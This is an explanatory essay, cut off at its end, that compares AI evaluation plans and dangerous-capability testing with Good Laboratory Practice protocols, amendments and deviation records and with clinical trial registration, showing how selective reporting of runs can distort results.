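# Protocols, amendments and deviation records as a model for AI evaluation plans

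## What is an AI evaluation, and what can be changed in it after results are seen?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers give the model a set of tasks, grade its responses and draw a conclusion from the score. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run evaluations to compare and advertise their models, and to find out whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Several of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which test results trigger which safeguards, so a release may depend on a single score.

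A careful tester first writes an evaluation plan that states what the test will cover, how it will run and what each result will mean. Consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from NIST, the US standards agency. Nearly every part of an AI test is software, so a tester who dislikes the first score can reword an instruction in a minute, run the test again and report only the second score.

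Other fields have dealt with this for longer. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the set of rules for safety studies that companies submit to drug and chemical regulators, requires each study to follow a signed written protocol. Staff record an intended change to the protocol as an amendment and an unintended departure from it as a deviation.

Preregistration, common in medicine and psychology, means filing a time-stamped plan before collecting any data, in a place where nobody can silently alter it. Readers can then compare the published result with the plan and distinguish tests the researchers specified in advance from patterns they noticed afterwards.

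### One danger test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks. Staff can't test it on a real power grid, so they need substitute tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual sequence: work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that measure its ability to do so, try to get the model to perform them, and take some action, such as withholding the model, if it succeeds. For cyberattacks, the proxy is often a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a piece of text (the flag) that a tester has hidden in a target computer. The developer in this example picks 100 of these challenges.

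Staff then choose a version of the model. There are usually several: snapshots from different points in training, and perhaps one without the training that makes the public model refuse harmful requests. They write the prompts, the instructions given to the model, and wrap the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They decide how many attempts it gets at each task and how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) it may use. A script checks the flags, and staff turn the results into one score, say the number of tasks solved out of 100. They compare the score with the pass criterion, the result needed to treat the model as below a given level of danger. Here the criterion is 44 successes or fewer. The model scores 41, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards.

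Staff made a choice at every step, and they could revisit any of those choices after seeing a score.

| Step | What staff choose | A change after seeing the score | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot, refusals on or off, hosting | Report the snapshot with the more welcome score | Prompts and scaffold |
| Tasks | Which tasks count | Drop some as faulty | Prompts and scaffold |
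| Prompts | Wording, worked examples | Reword until the score moves | Prompts and scaffold |
| Scaffold | Tools, memory, error handling | Add or remove a tool | Prompts and scaffold |
| Attempts | Tries per task, token limit, staff time | Stop early, or keep going | Elicitation effort |
| Grading | What counts as solved, how to treat refusals | Regrade doubtful answers | Pass criteria |
| Score | Any success, or the average over attempts | Switch from one to the other | Pass criteria |
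| Criterion and decision | The cut-off and what follows from it | Move the cut-off | Pass criteria |

The grouping is a little rough. It puts model version and task list with prompts and scaffold because all four describe the test setup, and grading with pass criteria because both determine how the model's performance is judged.

### How much each kind of choice matters

Small differences in prompting can yield large differences in scores, according to *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty choices of this kind, from the order of the instructions to the rule for retrying failed responses. It then shows their combined effect in an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have just seen to pull their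 next estimate towards it. Across 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment, the measured effect ran from the reverse of the human pattern to well above the human range. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, since the versions covered nine of them. But a researcher could report any one of the 2,430 versions, and a reader would see nothing odd.

Vaccaro adds that running another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. That is true of short question-and-answer experiments but much less so of danger tests, where one attempt can use tens of millions of tokens (see below).

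Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the possible gain to that from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. Elicitation effort includes both staff time and the number of tokens a model may use, and the token limit is easier to measure. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, around 8% of a set of cyber tasks were solved only when models could use 10 million tokens or more. The same work estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could complete tasks that take humans roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, this rose to roughly 14 hours. A developer that cleared only models below, say, 8 hours would clear these models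 under the lower limit and hold them back under the higher one.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, which are standard task sets for comparing models. On FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the spread was wide and there were only 12 problems. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. Letting the models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Changing the number of permitted answers can therefore affect scores more than changing the token limit, so a plan that fixes only the token limit still allows changes that could substantially alter the results.

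Changing how answers are graded can change a result without any new runs. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave credit if any of a model's answers to a task was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs where models got no feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Criteria written in ordinary language leave even more room for change, because a small rewording can turn a fail into a pass. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) addressed this by putting the predictions, pass and fail criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in one file before any data existed. AISI was still working towards defining in advance which results would count as exceeding a danger threshold, according to its 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

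### Two temptations

A high score on a capability benchmark helps a developer sell its product. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol that Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose for planning AI evaluations, lists ways a commercial developer could present a system in a positive light: reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well, choosing the most flattering metric, and comparing it with rivals only where the comparison is favourable. Extra elicitation belongs on that list, because the model looks better the more prompts staff try.

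In a test for dangerous abilities, the convenient score is a low one. Barnett and Thiergart point out the assumption that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and is safe to deploy, if evaluators cannot get it to do well on the proxy tasks. Weak elicitation then produces a false negative, in which a dangerous model appears safe. A team that spent two weeks tuning prompts for a coding benchmark and two days on the cyber test would get favorable results from both, even if it conducted every run honestly.

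Bug fixing is lopsided in the same way. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to read failed runs and odd outputs and to consider rerunning whatever a fault affected. Such changes improve the test, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, a broken tool produces the low score the developer was hoping for, so staff have less reason to look for the fault.

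Much of the case for preregistration rests on examples of researchers who hoped to find an effect and searched until they had one. A GLP study looks more like a danger test, since the maker of a new pesticide hopes that the laboratory animals stay healthy. A plan that only restricts extra tuning would address inflated benchmark scores but not danger tests run with too little effort, so the plan for a danger test also has to set a minimum of effort.

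### Tuning tasks and counted tasks

Elicitation can also inflate scores. If staff try forty prompts on the same 100 tasks and keep the best, that prompt wins partly because it is better and partly because it happens to suit those tasks, so its score will overstate how well the model does on new ones. The standard remedy in machine learning is to tune on some tasks and measure the score on others.

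As a starting point, NAAIMES recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the counted test, which staff should not look at while they tune. The network calls tuning on the counted tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the first two sets is usually what matters.

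The split protects only against overstated results, since a weak prompt will still be weak on the counted tasks. It also works only if staff run the counted set once, and the split alone does not show that they did. This is presumably why NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded.

Researchers can also hold back the model instead of the tasks, by registering a protocol before the model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then ran it on six models released later. This suits studies of language models in general, but it is less useful to a developer evaluating one new model, because prompts tuned on the previous model may elicit weaker performance from the new one.

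Some tuning therefore has to happen after the plan exists, when testers first get the model. AISI's 2024 approach allowed for this by including guidelines for elicitation but leaving out the final prompts and settings. The institute wrote and approved its experiments and draft reports before receiving a model. It called this preregistration, and NAAIMES now defines the word in nearly the same terms. Neither definition requires a time-stamped copy outside the testing team. Preregistration in this looser sense helps testers plan, but an outsider may still have nothing to compare the result with.

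### The lowest of five scores

In the earlier example, a model is cleared if it succeeds on 44 or fewer of 100 cyber tasks. If its true success rate is 50%, a perfectly accurate test would not clear it. But if each task is an independent coin flip, the score follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and a single honest run has about a 14% chance of clearing the model by luck.

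Now suppose staff build five setups, differing in prompt or scaffold. All five are equally good, their runs are independent of one another, and the developer reports only the lowest score. The model escapes clearance only if all five scores come out at 45 or more, and the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − 0.136)⁵ ≈ 0.52.

Selection alone raises the chance of wrongly clearing the model from 14% with one run to 52% with five. The chance is the same whether staff ran all five and picked one that passed, or stopped at the first run that passed. If this were a capability benchmark and the developer reported the highest of the five scores, the chance of reporting 56 or more would also be about 52%.

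The assumptions behind these chances err in opposite directions. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes scores on a fixed set of tasks vary less than coin flips would. If the model solves half the tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the two chances fall to about 8% and 36%. If it always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the rest, it scores 50 every time, and rerunning never produces a passing score. Unequal setups raise the chances, and by more. If one of the five elicits only a 40% success rate, the chance that at least one gives a passing score rises to about 90%. This seems to be the bigger danger in practice, since picking the lowest score tends to pick the worst elicitation.

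Splitting the tasks has a drawback here too. If staff keep 75 of the 100 for tuning and count the other 25, with the criterion still at 44%, the coin-flip model passes a single honest run about 35% of the time. Staff have to set the criterion and the number of counted tasks together in the plan.

The correction is to average all five scores and compare the average with 44. Under the coin-flip assumptions, the chance of clearing the model is then about 0.4%. A reader can't make this correction without the four scores that the developer left out.

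## What does Good Laboratory Practice require when a study plan changes?

Suppose a pesticide maker commissions five rat studies at one laboratory and sends the regulator only the most reassuring one. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) still requires the laboratory to list the other four on its master schedule of all GLP studies and to keep the signed protocol of each. If the company stopped a study halfway, the schedule should show that. Government inspectors can read these records, but the public can't. A laboratory can also keep perfect records of a badly designed study.

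### Where the rules came from and where they stand

The US rules followed a laboratory scandal in the 1970s. Chemical and drug companies had relied on a laboratory called Industrial Bio-Test to show that their products were safe. Some of its rats died of thirst, while clogged water nozzles and drain hoses drenched others in cold spray. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audited 867 of the laboratory's studies, it invalidated 618 (71%) because the data did not match how staff had run the studies, according to webinar slides from FDA (2017). The FDA proposed its GLP regulations in November 1976 and issued the final version in December 1978 as Part 58 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 58).

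The FDA trimmed the rules in 1987 to reduce paperwork, and in 2016 it proposed a much larger rewrite. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) would have required laboratories to run a complete quality system, with more duties for managers and more written procedures, as Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Proposes New Rule to Overhaul Regulations for Nonclinical Studies*. The opening section of Part 58 does not reflect that proposal. The government's online edition, eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope*, is current to 16 June 2026 and gives 1999 as the year of the last amendment. In September 2026, FDA (2026) announced a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations, to accommodate methods such as human cells and computer models. The rule widens the choice of tests without changing the standards of evidence.

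The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, have rules similar to Part 58. The EPA's rules cover chemicals, and their protocol section, eCFR's *§ 792.120 Protocol*, opens with the same sentence as the FDA's. The OECD's Principles of GLP call the protocol the study plan. FDA's *Protocol and Conduct* sets the three texts side by side, and they differ less than one might expect.

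### What the protocol has to contain

Under section 58.120, every study needs an approved written protocol that gives its objectives and all its methods. The list of required contents is quite specific. It covers:

- the purpose of the study, the substance under test, the laboratory, and the sponsor (the company that pays for the study or submits it)
- the species, strain, sex, age, weight range, number and source of the animals
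- the diet, with limits on contaminants that could interfere with the study
- each dose, and how and how often staff will give it
- the type and frequency of every measurement
- the experimental design, including the methods for controlling bias
- the statistical methods and the records the laboratory will keep

Unlike the FDA's text, the EPA and OECD versions also require the laboratory to explain why it chose that kind of animal and that way of giving the substance.

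None of the three lists includes a pass criterion. A protocol specifies how staff will weigh the animals' livers and which statistical test they will use, but not necessarily how much heavier a liver must be before the substance counts as harmful. Scientific reviewers at the regulator make that judgement later. An AI developer who copied the GLP list would therefore leave out the threshold its release decision depends on.

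A protocol can refer to the laboratory's standard operating procedures, the written instructions for recurring work such as weighing animals or calibrating a balance, instead of describing every routine technique. Managers have to approve significant changes to these procedures in writing, and the laboratory keeps a dated file of every past version. The study director has to authorise any departure from the procedures during a study. The study director cannot rewrite them, according to FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers*, a digest of the agency's replies to laboratories in the first two years of the rules.

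The same digest describes a firm whose pathologists wanted to take extra tissue from the animals in a regulated study for exploratory research. The FDA answered that the protocol should mention the extra tissue, and that the final report must include any exploratory result that would influence the interpretation of the main study.

Laboratories that repeat the same short test don't need to write a full study plan each time. The OECD allows a general study plan with a short supplement for each study. Since 1987 the FDA has let a laboratory use a single "umbrella" protocol to put several substances through one common procedure, or one substance through a battery of tests. One commenter worried that laboratories would struggle to keep track of amendments to such a long document. The FDA agreed that they might, and let laboratories decide whether to use an umbrella protocol.

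### The signature that starts the study

One person, the study director, is responsible for the conduct of the whole study, the interpretation of its results and the final report. When a commenter asked the FDA to reduce this to a coordinating role, the agency refused. It explained in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), the notice on that year's revisions, that its inspections had shown that without a single responsible person, staff could get conflicting instructions and carry out the protocol wrongly. Replacing the study director counts as a change to the protocol.

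The study begins on the day the study director signs the protocol, and it goes onto the master schedule that day. In 1981 the FDA counted the start from the day the laboratory's managers approved the protocol. After the study director signs, staff can change the protocol only by the amendment procedure. Before then they can redraft it as often as they like, and section 58.120 does not require a record of the drafts.

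Preliminary work also falls outside the system. The FDA exempts basic exploratory studies, and according to its 1981 answers, a company that submits preliminary exploratory work should attach a brief statement that it is exempt. The master schedule has to list only studies intended to support an application to the regulator. A sponsor could therefore learn much about a substance before the first signature without listing any of that work. This is reasonable, since someone has to find out roughly which doses to use, but it leaves the pilot runs that shaped the study out of the record.

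### Amendments and deviations

After the signature, the kind of change determines what staff have to write and where they keep it.

| What happens | What the laboratory writes | Where the record stays |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide to change the plan | An amendment with the reason, signed and dated by the study director | With the protocol |
| Staff depart from the plan unintentionally | A deviation record that describes and explains the departure | With the raw data |
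| Someone corrects a measurement | A new entry that leaves the old one legible, with reason, date and name | In the raw data |
| The sponsor stops the study | An amendment that explains why, and a new status for the study | With the protocol and on the master schedule |
| Someone finds an error in the signed report | A report amendment that identifies the changed part and gives the reason | With the final report |

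The US and OECD rules on amendments are almost the same. Every change to an approved protocol needs a written reason and the study director's dated signature. Neither requires the sponsor to sign, although a laboratory's own procedures may.

Under the OECD rule for deviations, the study director, or the scientist in charge of one part of the study, should describe, explain, acknowledge and date the departure "in a timely fashion". The protocol sections of the FDA and EPA rules have no equivalent. In the United States, the duty comes from several other provisions, which the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* page reproduces with the rest of Part 58. The study director must ensure that staff note unforeseen circumstances when they occur and document their response. The quality assurance unit must check that nobody departed from the protocol without proper authorisation and documentation.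 The final report must describe every circumstance that may have affected data quality.

Before 1981, a laboratory asked the FDA whether a small operational change forced by an unexpected event needs an amendment. The agency's rule of thumb was that if the event has an effect only once, such as a different date for collecting a sample or weighing the animals, staff need to report it only in the raw data and the final report. If it leads to a systematic change in the protocol or the standard procedures, it also needs an amendment. The study director can make the amendment after the change, but should do so as quickly as possible.

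Suppose a protocol schedules weekly weighing on Mondays. If the scale breaks one Monday and staff weigh the animals on Tuesday with a borrowed one, a note explaining the one-time delay is enough. If the laboratory then decides to weigh on Tuesdays for the rest of the study, it has changed the plan and needs an amendment, even if the first Tuesday has already passed.

The rule of thumb depends on how long a change lasts, while the distinction between amendments and deviations depends on whether the change was intended. The two tests usually agree, but not always. If a study director deliberately skips one blood sample because an animal is weak, the change is intended but happens only once. It is an amendment when judged by intent, but under the rule of thumb a note in the raw data and a line in the final report would be enough. Either way, there is a dated record with a reason, so an inspector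 trying to reconstruct the study loses little information.

The handling of repeated deviations is a bigger weakness. Ten late weighings recorded in separate notes look like accidents until somebody reads the notes together. The 1981 answer does not set a number at which one-time events become a systematic change, or a deadline in days for the amendment.

In 1987 the FDA confirmed that a laboratory does not break the rules merely because nobody authorised an unanticipated deviation in advance, and gave a fire in the building as an example. It also made clear that quality assurance staff are responsible for finding deviations but do not approve them. The agency rejected a commenter's proposal to hold these staff responsible only for deviations they already knew about, because this would have removed their responsibility for detecting the others.

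### Corrections to the data and the final report

Section 58.130 applies the same approach to individual measurements. Staff must record observations promptly, in ink, with a date and a signature or initials. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, give the reason, and sign and date the change. The OECD asks for an audit trail for automatically collected data that keeps every earlier value and links each change to a person. The FDA's 1981 answers ruled out deletion in computerised systems, where staff could change an entry only by adding a dated amendment with the reason.

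The records are less complete where a result depends on expert judgement. A pathologist examining tissue under a microscope may revise a diagnosis several times before signing a report. In 1987 the FDA decided that the pathologist's interim notes are not raw data, partly because they change so often, and that only the signed report counts. The FDA relied instead on the requirement that laboratories keep the slides, so a second pathologist can examine the same tissue and reach an independent view.

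The final report must include the objectives and procedures in the approved protocol, along with any changes to them. If staff discover a deviation only after the study has ended, they still have to describe it in the report. The quality assurance unit adds a signed statement with the dates of its inspections and of its reports to managers and the study director. The study ends when the study director signs the report. After that, corrections and additions need a report amendment, even when a reviewer asked for the change. The OECD said in an answer posted in August 2026 that the amendment must contain the original passage, the new one, a justification, the study director's signature and a fresh quality assurance statement. The study director should promptly send the amendment to the sponsor, who passes it on to the regulator.

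Under Part 58, laboratories can discard most records two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after the sponsor submits the results, whichever comes first.

### Stopping a study and reopening a report

A sponsor may end a study early for many reasons, including a commercial decision to drop the product, illness among the animals or an unwelcome result. The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* require an amendment in every such case, whether the experiments are still under way or have finished without a report. Stopping is an intended change to the plan, and without an amendment the protocol on file would not match the study that was carried out.

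A study normally leaves the master schedule when the study director signs the final report. A stopped study may never have a final report, and its entry on the schedule could then be the only sign, outside its own file, that it existed. In its *Position Paper Regarding Possible Influence of Sponsors on Conclusions of GLP Studies* (2020), the OECD therefore asks laboratories to mark stopped studies as such. It asks the same for studies that a sponsor has moved out of GLP partway through, since sponsors could otherwise easily escape the rules while continuing the work. The laboratory should keep the messages in which the sponsor justified its decision. Some national authorities also expect a summary of the findings so far, checked by quality assurance staff.

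The schedule was designed to help managers plan workload, not to catch selective reporting. The FDA explained in 1987 that managers need to know whether they have enough rooms, animals and trained people for upcoming studies. For that reason it insisted that laboratories index the schedule by substance as well as by study number. This also helps inspectors, because it groups all of one laboratory's studies of a chemical. But each laboratory keeps its own schedule. If a sponsor spread the five rat studies across five laboratories, only one would appear on each schedule, and an inspector at any one laboratory would see nothing unusual.

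After the study director signs the final report, the sponsor can still ask for corrections but can rarely get the data reanalysed. Under the OECD position paper, a report amendment should not be used to add new analyses or data except in exceptional circumstances, such as a request from the regulator that received the study. Authorities usually refuse requests from the sponsor or the laboratory, though most consider each case separately. The sponsor already knows the result by then, and if it could reopen the report at will, it could keep changing the analysis until a worrying finding disappeared. If an authority allows new analyses or data, the original data stay in the report, the amendment includes the reason, and any extra laboratory work also needs a study plan amendment.

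However, the restrictions on changing the report apply only once it is signed. Sponsors commonly comment on a draft before then, when the results are already known. The OECD's guidance for this stage is less strict. It recommends that laboratories keep the drafts or the correspondence, and strongly recommends that quality assurance staff audit the report after the study director has worked in the sponsor's comments.

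### The monkeys that stopped being dosed

*Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Case Studies* (Lanning and Chen, 2022), a presentation to laboratories by FDA staff, includes a case that shows how these rules apply in practice. The presenters spoke for themselves and not for the agency. A laboratory was testing a drug on 36 macaques: three males and three females in a control group, and five of each sex at a low, a middle and a high dose. Staff injected the animals twice a day for four days and were then to inject them once a week, over 28 days in all, followed by a 14-day recovery period.

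On day 2 the high-dose females fell ill after the morning injection, and three of the five got worse after the afternoon one. On the morning of day 3 they were sicker, and blood results pointed to dehydration and kidney trouble. At noon the study director and the veterinarian decided to stop dosing all the high-dose females. The study director drafted an amendment, sent it to the sponsor to sign, and emailed the technical staff to stop the injections. The laboratory's own procedures required the sponsor's signature.

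At 4 p.m. staff dosed every animal except the high-dose females. Three of those females continued to decline, and staff euthanised them. On day 4 the sponsor returned the signed amendment, the study director signed it, and the laboratory distributed it to the study staff. The remaining animals survived to the end of the study.

Lanning and Chen asked the audience whether a protocol deviation had occurred. Three of the four possible answers were no, on the grounds that the amendment covered the change, that the email covered it, or that staff had acted for the animals' welfare. The fourth was yes, because the amendment did not cover the change in dosing. The slides do not give the correct answer, but the inspection finding on the next slide suggests it was the fourth. The inspection found that the quality assurance unit had failed to determine whether staff had departed from the protocol without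 proper authorisation and documentation. The approved protocol still required the injections when staff withheld them on the afternoon of day 3.

This seems at first to clash with the 1981 rule of thumb. Stopping all further doses for a whole group is a systematic change, so it needed an amendment, but the amendment could follow the change. The study director drafted one immediately and had it signed within about a day, which is surely rapid. On that reading, the laboratory did what the FDA had told laboratories to do.

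The two fit together if an amendment and a deviation record serve different purposes. Under the 1981 answer, one-time events go into the raw data and the final report, and a systematic change also needs an amendment. The amendment changes the plan only from the date it is signed, so the injection missed on day 3 was still a departure from the plan. For the interval before the signature, the laboratory needed a short dated note explaining that staff had withheld the dose, why, and that an amendment was coming. The inspectors found that quality assurance staff had missed the gap. They did not fault the decision to stop dosing, which hardly anyone would dispute.

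The laboratory's procedures also made the gap longer than it had to be under the US rules. Section 58.120 requires only the study director's signature, and the director could have signed the amendment at noon on day 3. Waiting for the sponsor added most of a day.

Even when the reason for a deviation is obvious and the amendment is hours away, the deviation should be recorded because readers need to know the actual dosing to interpret the results. If the injections began on day 1, the high-dose females had received five of the eight planned for the first four days, and they received none of the weekly ones. The study later found kidney damage that increased with dose. A reader who assumed that the high-dose females had received every injection would overestimate how much of the drug it took to cause this damage.

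Lanning and Chen's slide lists missed deviations among the most common findings from GLP inspections, along with inaccurate data records, missing standard procedures, and quality assurance units that did not review the final report. The slide gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often laboratories miss deviations. It does show that the problem was still common more than forty years after the rules took effect, in laboratories that knew they would be inspected. Inspectors can cite only what they find, so the list would not include a departure that left no trace in any record.

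### What quality assurance staff and inspectors check

The quality assurance unit must be independent of the study it checks, but it can belong to the same company. In a small laboratory it can be one person, and someone who works on one study can check another. The unit inspects each study at least once while it is in progress, compares the final report with the raw data, and reports to the study director and managers.

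Quality assurance staff do not assess whether a study was a good idea. When one of them asked the FDA how to audit pathology findings without expertise in pathology, the agency replied that it did not expect them to evaluate the science or second-guess the procedures. They should check that the study's staff followed the protocol, the standard procedures and the regulations, and that the summary matched the underlying records. The FDA also said that its own inspectors should not comment on the scientific merits of a protocol or on the interpretation in a final report. The reviewers at headquarters who evaluate the product do that. The FDA said the study's own scientists should decide whether a protocol has enough animals or the right doses, with the help of published guidelines and advice from regulators.

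This division of labour lets non-experts check whether a study followed its protocol. Someone with no expertise in kidney toxicity can notice that the protocol required an injection and that the dosing record shows none. The drawback is that a study can pass every check and still be unable to detect the harm it was meant to look for.

A laboratory must let the FDA inspect and copy its records, and the agency will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses. The sponsor must still meet any duty to submit the results, so a company can't hide an unfavourable study by having its laboratory turn inspectors away. The FDA can also issue warning letters. *FDA warning letters raise concerns about CGMP, GLP violations*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, summarises one sent to a research laboratory. The FDA's concerns included whether the final report adequately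 described what the animals had gone through.

Quality assurance findings are the one deliberate exception. Inspectors can see when quality assurance staff carried out an inspection, and of what, but Part 58 does not let them routinely inspect what the staff found or recommended. The OECD is a little less strict. Some national authorities occasionally read these findings to check that the system works, but the OECD forbids inspectors from using them as an easy way to locate a laboratory's problems. The aim is candour, because people tend to soften criticisms they expect an outsider to read. As a result, the best-informed account of what went wrong in a study is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

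The public sees much less than inspectors do. GLP has no public registry like those where medical researchers file their trial plans. Protocols, amendments and deviation records stay in the laboratory's archive or with the sponsor. In 1981 the FDA would release an inspection report to people who requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, but only after it had finished acting on the report and removed any trade secrets. The laboratory may list the sponsor in code on the master schedule, as long as it reveals the name to the FDA on request. An independent toxicologist who suspects that a company changed its plan after seeing the results therefore has to rely on an inspector having checked.

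### Pressure from sponsors

The company that wants a product approved usually pays for the study of its safety, and sometimes carries it out. The OECD's 2020 position paper describes how this can influence a study. A contract laboratory may want to please a client. A sponsor may choose the outside laboratories that do parts of the work, deal with them without the study director's knowledge, or supply its own staff. It may also hold up a draft report for months, so that the study does not formally end.

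The remedy for most of these problems is another record. The laboratory keeps its correspondence with the sponsor, the study director takes part in every exchange about the study, and the report states which work the sponsor's staff did. Only a few measures limit what the sponsor can do. For example, to keep the sponsor from delaying the report, the OECD advises laboratories to set a deadline in the study plan or the contract, after which the study director issues the report with or without the sponsor's comments.

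The OECD accepts that a sponsor may be justified in having its own pathologist review the slides, since the sponsor often knows the substance best, but it wants the laboratory to keep all correspondence about how the study pathologist and the sponsor's pathologist read the tissue. This partly makes up for the FDA's decision not to count the pathologist's interim notes as raw data, because if a diagnosis were softened after the sponsor's pathologist commented, the messages would be on file.

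When the sponsor and the laboratory belong to the same organisation, as often happens in large companies, the OECD strongly recommends that the study director and the sponsor's representative be different people. It also asks for clearly defined roles and documented decisions. It does not require an outside laboratory, so a company that tests its own product can comply fully with GLP. Its staff must then record every change they make, and the colleagues who see those records work for the same company.

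The OECD paper concludes that the GLP principles and guidance had not sufficiently covered sponsor influence. Its additions are mostly recommendations. They make it easier for an inspector to trace sponsor pressure afterwards but do little to reduce the incentive behind it.

### Does compliance show that a study is good science?

One sharp dispute over GLP concerned bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and food-can linings that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) objected that the FDA and its European counterpart had relied mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies that found the chemical safe at low doses, and had given much less weight to many academic studies that reported harm. They argued that the GLP studies had serious flaws, including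 the use of a rat strain that responds weakly to oestrogen, and that the agencies had mistaken good record-keeping for good science. In their view, a finding is reliable when it has been independently replicated with the most sensitive methods available, and GLP requires neither replication nor the use of those methods.

Rochelle Tyl, who had directed the criticised studies, replied the same year in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation and Risk Assessment*. Tyl defended the studies less on the basis of GLP than on the basis of the official testing guidelines they had also followed, which call for measurements that other laboratories have already validated. In Tyl's view, small exploratory studies are good at finding possible effects, but larger and longer studies are then needed to find out whether those effects lead to harm. Tyl also pointed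 out that reviews of the whole body of evidence had repeatedly found no harm to human development or reproduction from low doses taken by mouth.

Myers and colleagues were right on the narrow question of what GLP compliance proves, and the FDA had already conceded the point in its 1981 answers, which told inspectors not to judge scientific merit. But it doesn't follow that regulators should ignore GLP status. An academic study may use a better strain of rat and still leave outsiders no way to tell whether the researchers dropped a group of animals or switched the main measurement. A regulator choosing between that study and a GLP study has to weigh the better design of the first against the ability to check how the second was carried out.

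Later research on bisphenol A supports keeping the two apart. In the joint US project CLARITY-BPA, government scientists ran a large rat study under GLP, and university laboratories examined animals and tissues from the same experiment. The FDA's scientists concluded in 2018 that the chemical had minimal effects at low doses, while several of the university teams reported effects at the lowest dose. The two groups disagreed about which measurements mattered, and shared records could not settle that. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of changes in the immune cells of mice.

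## Have registered plans exposed changes in clinical trials and psychology?

A GLP laboratory keeps its protocol and amendments in a private archive, but researchers who test treatments on people usually have to post at least a summary of their plan on a public website, where anyone can compare it with what they later publish. This helps only if the plan is specific enough for a change to show, someone checks, and someone acts on what the check finds. Medicine and psychology have had many such changes, but few people have checked for them, and corrections have been rare.

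### How trial registration became compulsory

A clinical trial tests a treatment on patients or volunteers, usually by giving it to one randomly chosen group and something else to another. Without a public list of trials, outsiders can't tell how many trials a company ran but didn't publish.

In 1997, the US Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act, which created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). The site opened in 2000. Each entry has to state the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. Outcomes are what the researchers measure in the participants, such as deaths within five years, and the primary outcome is the one meant to decide whether the treatment worked.

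The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading medical journals, declared that from 2005 its members would not consider unregistered trials for publication. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) calls this the key driver of registration.

A second US law, in 2007, extended the legal duty to register to cover most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest safety stage. It also requires many of these trials to post results and provides for fines. The law allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, but the editors require it by the time anyone enrols. A trial can therefore comply with the law and still be ineligible for publication in a member journal.

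### What a registry shows that a private protocol does not

Suppose researchers register a trial of a blood pressure drug in 2019, with strokes within four years as the primary outcome. In late 2023, a month after the last patient's final visit, somebody changes the primary outcome to blood pressure after one year. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps both versions of the entry and the date of the edit. A reader can see that the primary outcome changed after the data were collected, which is hard to explain innocently. If the researchers never publish, the entry still shows that the trial existed.

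The registry's edit history shows the old wording, the new wording and the date, but it doesn't normally include the reason for the change, which a GLP amendment must give.

Reporting a different main result from the one in the plan without saying so is outcome switching. The temptation is strong because trials measure so many things. In the 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues examined, researchers had planned an average of about 14 outcomes each. A conventional test wrongly favours a useless treatment 2.5% of the time and wrongly condemns it another 2.5% of the time. If the 14 outcomes were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would favour a useless drug is

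1 − 0.975¹⁴ ≈ 0.30.

Researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards would then have a 30% chance of reporting a success, compared with 2.5% for those who stick to the plan. Outcomes within a real trial tend to be correlated, so the true figure is lower than 30% but still well above 2.5%.

### Checking 67 trials as journals published them

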